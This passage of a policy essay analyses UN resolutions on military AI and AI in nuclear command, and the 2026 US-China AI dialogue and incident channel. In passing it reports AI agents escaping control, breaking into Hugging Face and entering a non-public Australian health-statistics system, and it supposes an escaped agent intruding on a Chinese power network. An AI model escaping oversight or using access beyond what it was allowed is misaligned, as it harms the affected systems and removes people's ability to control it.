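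The change of government in Washington explains these losses better than alarming language does, and votes at the UN allow a fairly clean test of this. In 2024 South Korea and the Netherlands took the REAIM agenda to the General Assembly in a resolution on military AI. The United States voted for it, and only Russia and North Korea voted against. In November 2025 a similar text passed the First Committee by 166 votes to 5, with five abstentions, but this time the United States voted against it, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

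The American government changed between the two votes, while the description of the danger stayed nearly the same. The new government objected that the resolution risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control." The resolution's main practical step was a three-day meeting in 2026 for states to exchange views, so the Americans were evidently worried about where the process might lead.

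The mild language helped bring a very large majority of UN members to agree that military AI needs international discussion, and it kept the scope wide enough to include targeting software. But none of these texts is binding or gives governments a way to check what others have done. A country that endorsed the Seoul blueprint could ignore it without breaking any law, and other countries would probably not find out.

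### AI in nuclear command

The danger of military AI is easiest to describe as a catastrophe when the AI is part of a nuclear command system. These systems include the satellites and radars that watch for an attack, the computers that combine their data, and the links that carry orders to missile crews and submarines. If AI mistook a flock of birds or a software glitch for incoming missiles, a president might have only minutes to discover the mistake.

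In 2025 Mexico proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on this risk. Diplomats had been working on the draft since July, and Mexico assured them that the resolution would cost nothing and create no new body. The Mexican delegate presented it to the First Committee on October 30 and said that failing to act could lead to "a catastrophic scenario," according to the UN's *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), another machine transcript.

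The committee approved the text the next day by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Reaching Critical Will's disarmament newsletter, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*). On December 1 the full Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the UN. The remaining nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. So none of the nine nuclear-armed states, which include several pairs of enemies, voted for the text.

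In the final text, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that AI will not initiate a decision to use these weapons. In the preamble, the Assembly warns that AI systems may malfunction, suffer intrusions or produce false outputs, with "serious and catastrophic outcomes" such as an accidental launch.

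#### Did the word "catastrophic" cost votes?

This wording lost the resolution a little support. Switzerland voted for the resolution as a whole but abstained in a separate vote on that paragraph. Its delegate said the wording might overstate the risk by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident, and that it confused the weaknesses of AI with those of digital systems in general (the UN's *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025)). Japan abstained on the whole text because it wanted more balance between risks and opportunities. Australia made a similar complaint but voted in favor.

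Egypt, by contrast, complained that the resolution was too weak. It objected to the title, saying the dangers were "real and not possible," and regretted that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition to reach agreement. The Egyptian delegate said nuclear-weapon states had "still elected to turn their back." If Egypt is right, softening the text won over some countries in the middle but none of the nuclear-weapon states, whose support mattered most.

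In its explanation of vote, Russia did not object to the description of the danger. It argued that nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject mainly among themselves, as part of wider talks on strategic stability. It also called the resolution premature because governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant.

#### Why states that accept human control voted no

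Several of the opponents had already promised human control. Britain, France and the United States did so in 2022, and China and the United States made a joint statement on it in November 2024. Mexico cited these promises approvingly in the preamble of the text that the opponents voted against.

Their promises are narrower than what the Assembly demanded. The American and Chinese presidents spoke of human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons." The British and French commitment covers "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions." The Assembly's demand covers the command, control and communications systems themselves. If an air force used AI to sort satellite images and warn of a launch, the American and Chinese promise would allow it as long as a president made the decision. The British and French commitment would probably require a person to check the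 warning. Under the Assembly's wording, people would have to control and oversee the whole system, including the software that routes its messages.

Military planners have reasons to want that flexibility. General Anthony Cotton, then the commander of American nuclear forces, said in October 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. Russia inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system meant to allow retaliation even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. It reportedly relied on officers in a bunker to launch the missiles, but the Russian military would not welcome foreign questions about how much of it is automatic.

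Britain and France offer a better test than the United States, whose government changed in January 2025. Both endorsed the Seoul blueprint, including its sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, in September 2024, then voted against Mexico's text 14 months later. Keir Starmer and Emmanuel Macron were in office both times, and their view of the danger had probably not changed much. However, the Seoul blueprint was voluntary, used the two countries' own formula and was drafted among friendly governments. Mexico's text used broader wording, included a request that they publish their policies, and was put to a vote in a forum where countries without nuclear weapons have a large majority.

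The link to disarmament may also have put off France, the United Kingdom and the United States, but it is unlikely to have decided their votes on its own. The Assembly presented human control as a stopgap until states eliminate nuclear weapons, and in their *Explanation of vote* (2025) on the committee's nuclear resolutions, the three states said they shared the ultimate goal of a world without such weapons.

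#### What the resolution can do

The Assembly votes by majority, so the nuclear-armed states could not block the resolution, but they can ignore it. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, describes the resolution as a cautious move toward reducing risk, but argues that rivalry and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states will limit it. RSIS is a little more hopeful, and thinks the resolution has created an important platform for discussing the human role. The Assembly also put the subject on the agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026.

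Supporters of limits did worse at the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which works by consensus and includes the five recognized nuclear powers. Negotiators dropped AI from the draft and still failed to agree on a document. AI probably didn't cause the failure, because the parties had enough other disagreements.

Verification would be harder here than in either of the other negotiations. To confirm that a person controls a nuclear command system, an inspector would have to know how warnings reach the leadership, how long each step takes and what happens if a link fails. An enemy planning a first strike would want the same information. For now, other governments can expect at most a published policy, and the Assembly asked for even that "without prejudice to national security."

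## What the United States and China have agreed on AI danger

The United States and China build nearly all of the most capable AI models, so limits on frontier AI would achieve little without them. In November 2023 both governments endorsed the Bletchley Declaration's statement that AI could cause "catastrophic" harm. Two weeks later, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California that their officials should hold talks on AI. Those talks did not go well, which suggests that a shared fear of catastrophe is not enough to produce an agreement.

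### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The delegations met once, in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who later joined Anthropic, co-led the American side. The Americans wanted to compare views on the risks of advanced AI and to complain about what they called China's misuse of it. They had said beforehand that they would not bargain over export controls, the subject China most wanted to raise. The Chinese delegation, led by the foreign ministry's head of North American affairs, protested American restrictions and wanted the UN to be the main forum for governing AI. The two governments issued separate accounts of the meeting, and the Biden administration left office without a second round. Both sides had accepted that AI was dangerous, but each thought the other was causing the most pressing problem.

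Biden and Xi made more progress in Lima that November, when they affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this statement in their separate accounts of the meeting.

The leaders were right to rule out AI control over the use of nuclear weapons, but they could agree on this because neither government had to give up anything it was planning to do. The United States had already made the same promise on its own, no Chinese leader is likely to want a machine that can start a nuclear war without him, and both armed forces could still use AI in early warning. The agreement did not cover chips, and neither side asked for verification. It also did not depend on wider nuclear talks, which China had suspended in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

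### What the leaders agreed in September 2026

The next agreement came under a US president who dismisses warnings of catastrophe. Shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York. China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI within the trade negotiations. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily, Bessent wanted an emergency line and a common understanding of the main dangers, including agents that escape control.

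Both governments then announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. They also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The presidents signed no treaty and set no limits on AI.

The two texts differ in small ways, as the passages in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show.

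| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence," as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China evidently did not consider itself bound by this. *Urgent* (2026), the bulletin on the outcome from the state news agency Xinhua, uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. When the presidents met again in November, the official Chinese account politely used Trump's term, *chaoji zhineng* (super intelligence), in reporting his remarks,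 but used *rengong zhineng* (artificial intelligence) in reporting Xi's.

Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the difference in wording does not show that Washington feared superhuman machines while Beijing was thinking of ordinary software. But the mismatch could cause trouble if officials ever had to apply the text. None of the systems that escaped in 2026 was superintelligent in the usual sense, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an escape could claim that it was not an "SI incident."

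### How the incident channel would work

Bessent described the channel as a way for either government to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. Suppose an American company's agent escapes during a test and gets into the network of a Chinese power company. A warning would probably have to go through these steps:

1. Someone at the AI company notices that the agent has escaped and works out where it went.
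2. The company tells the US government.
3. American officials decide whether the incident is serious enough to report to China.
4. They send a message that identifies the agent, explains that nobody ordered the intrusion, and gives the Chinese enough technical detail to block it.
5. Chinese officials confirm that they have received the message and compare it with what the power company is seeing.
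6. They pass it to whoever would otherwise be deciding how to retaliate.
7. The two sides stay in contact until the agent has stopped.

The first step could easily take too long. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in before OpenAI did, so in a similar case the Chinese victim might know about the attack well before Washington did. A useful channel would therefore have to carry questions as well as warnings. A similar intrusion has already happened in Australia, an American ally. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a government system for Medicare statistics, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia had little reason to suspect an American attack, but Chinese officials who found an American agent in one of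 their ministries might well suspect one.

By mid-November, neither government had publicly explained what counted as an incident, who would staff the channel, or what should happen after an alert. In an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, summarized by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

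Defining an incident is hard partly because many Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download. If a criminal in a third country used a Chinese model to attack an American hospital, Beijing might not know about it and would probably deny that it had anything to report. Washington might disagree, since Bessent has complained about Chinese models being used in cyberattacks.

Staffing matters because economic officials led the New York talks. They know each other well, but a treasury secretary is not the obvious person to call at night about an unknown agent inside a military network. The State Department already runs a center that exchanges nuclear notifications around the clock. It would need AI experts to judge a message about an escaped model, and China would need an equivalent.

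It is even less clear what should follow an alert. A government might fear that admitting to an escape would reveal a weakness or a secret capability. The recipient might suspect the sender of passing off a deliberate attack as an accident. To be convincing, the sender would have to share details that the recipient could check, and these might help the recipient build better models or defenses.

Chinese commentators had noticed the same gaps. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reprints an article by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The article called for the November talks to settle which incidents to report, how fast, and what to do if a side failed to report. It also called for the two countries to define "major risk" and serious loss of control together. People involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that both sides had left specific questions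 for November because time had been very short in September.

### The comparison with the 1963 hotline

People soon compared the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The original was a teletype link, because leaders thought written messages were less likely to cause misunderstandings than a conversation. During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington had needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's long messages. The short memorandum that set up the hotline in June 1963 made each government responsible for getting messages promptly to its leader, and an annex specified the cable route, the backup radio link and the equipment. The link was working by the end of August.

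The US-Soviet hotline never needed a definition of an incident, because the leaders could use it whenever they liked. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the aircraft heading toward the ship were only going to investigate. The Soviet Union might otherwise have seen their movement as an attack. An AI channel would serve much the same purpose, but its users, unlike Johnson, might not know what their own side's system was doing.

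Later agreements are closer to what Bessent described. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. They could define the trigger fairly clearly because the agreement concerned one kind of weapon. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their nuclear notification centers for cyber incidents too. The Obama administration used the link between these centers in October 2016 to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. Russia denied interfering. The link delivered the warning but did not settle who was responsible, and an AI channel could easily have the same problem.

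A hotline is also useless if one side doesn't answer. Washington and Beijing have had a defense telephone link since 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defense minister declined a call with the US defense secretary. Chinese officials tend to see such calls as a reward for good relations, while American officials want them most when relations are bad. This is a good reason to have duty officers exchange regular test messages, as the operators of the Moscow link did, so that contact does not depend on a minister agreeing to take a call.

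### What happened in November

On November 10, Bessent said at a gala in New York that the dialogue would cover rapid warnings, assessment of advanced models before deployment, and human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reported that he expected to discuss the subject with China during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen.

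Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit on November 19. Trump told NBC that they favored at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). The next day, Bessent told CNBC about a more specific agreement between the presidents, that no major military operation should be launched "without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

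The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention that agreement. It says Xi called for the two countries to communicate more, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, since it is close to his own position. But the evidence for this agreement comes from one side's television interview, whereas both governments put the nuclear promise in writing in 2024. As of November 28, neither government had explained how the new agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

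The understanding covers much more than nuclear weapons, but it may require very little in practice, because people already order major military operations. For example, Americans approved the strikes on Iran in February 2026, including the one on the school in Minab. The word "involved" could mean anything from an officer checking every target to a president approving a war and leaving the targets to software.

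It is less clear whether officials held the separate dialogue they had promised for November. Neither government appears to have announced one by early December, or to have published any rules for the incident channel. On November 24 the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), writing for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, still described the exchange as scheduled for that month. The governments may count the talks in Shenzhen as the exchange, or officials may have met privately. Either way, the three questions about the channel had not been answered publicly. The presidents did agree to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability," according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

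### Human control in Beijing, no new limits in Washington

Xi's call to keep AI under human control repeats a phrase that Chinese government ethics guidelines used in 2021, two years before the extinction statement and five years before the escapes of 2026. The phrase expresses a real concern, and since 2023 China has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering certain generative AI services to the public. But many of the requirements are about political content, so a model can pass by refusing to discuss topics such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, even if it is good at breaking into computers.

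China is also pushing hard for people to use AI. A 2025 government plan set adoption targets for AI agents and AI-equipped devices of 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The government has let Chinese companies publish powerful models. Its proposals for global governance mainly concern equal access, and none would cap what a Chinese laboratory may train. The phrase "human control" is therefore a poor guide to how much AI development Beijing would give up.

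*Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump said in Shenzhen he would not allow strong regulation meant to suppress AI, and that in September he had wanted to leave regulation where it was. The channel is compatible with this position and with his administration's rejection of global governance, because a line for warnings does not slow any American company or give an international body any power. It also leaves both countries with the same incentives to race as before.

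The United States and China kept competing over AI while they negotiated. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. Bessent told CNBC that the American lead was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, and that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition." Keeping the two issues separate helped in 2026 because China could accept a channel without first getting concessions on chips. In Geneva, the Chinese delegation had spent much of its time protesting the chip restrictions.

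### A first step or a substitute

Optimists see the channel as a first step. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability last. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before they need to. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting by sharing technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, but warned that distrust could hinder this.

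Abiri also calls the channel a good first step, but points out that it is useful only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, and he sees American policy as an obstacle. A harsher view is that the channel lets both presidents appear to have dealt with AI while avoiding that subject. A Manila Times story reprinted in ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) described the September visit as marked more by pomp than substance.

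The 1963 hotline is only weak evidence for the optimists' view. The test ban treaty followed within two months, but it came out of years of separate talks, and Washington and Beijing have no draft limits on AI that they could adopt if relations improved. The US-China channel could still keep an incident with an escaped AI agent from leading to war, which would justify the modest effort of setting it up. Calling the channel a substitute for limits is fair only if the two governments would otherwise have negotiated them, and there is little sign that they would.

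The effect of fear is also hard to find in this record. Trump got a dialogue and a channel despite denying the danger, while the Biden administration, which spoke more about catastrophic risk, got one sentence about nuclear weapons. Bessent did cite agents escaping control as a reason for talks, so by Floyd's test of securitization the danger influenced American conduct to some extent. But relations were warmer in 2026, and both presidents wanted results to announce. The break-in at Hugging Face probably had more influence than any general warning, because it gave officials a specific kind of accident to plan for.
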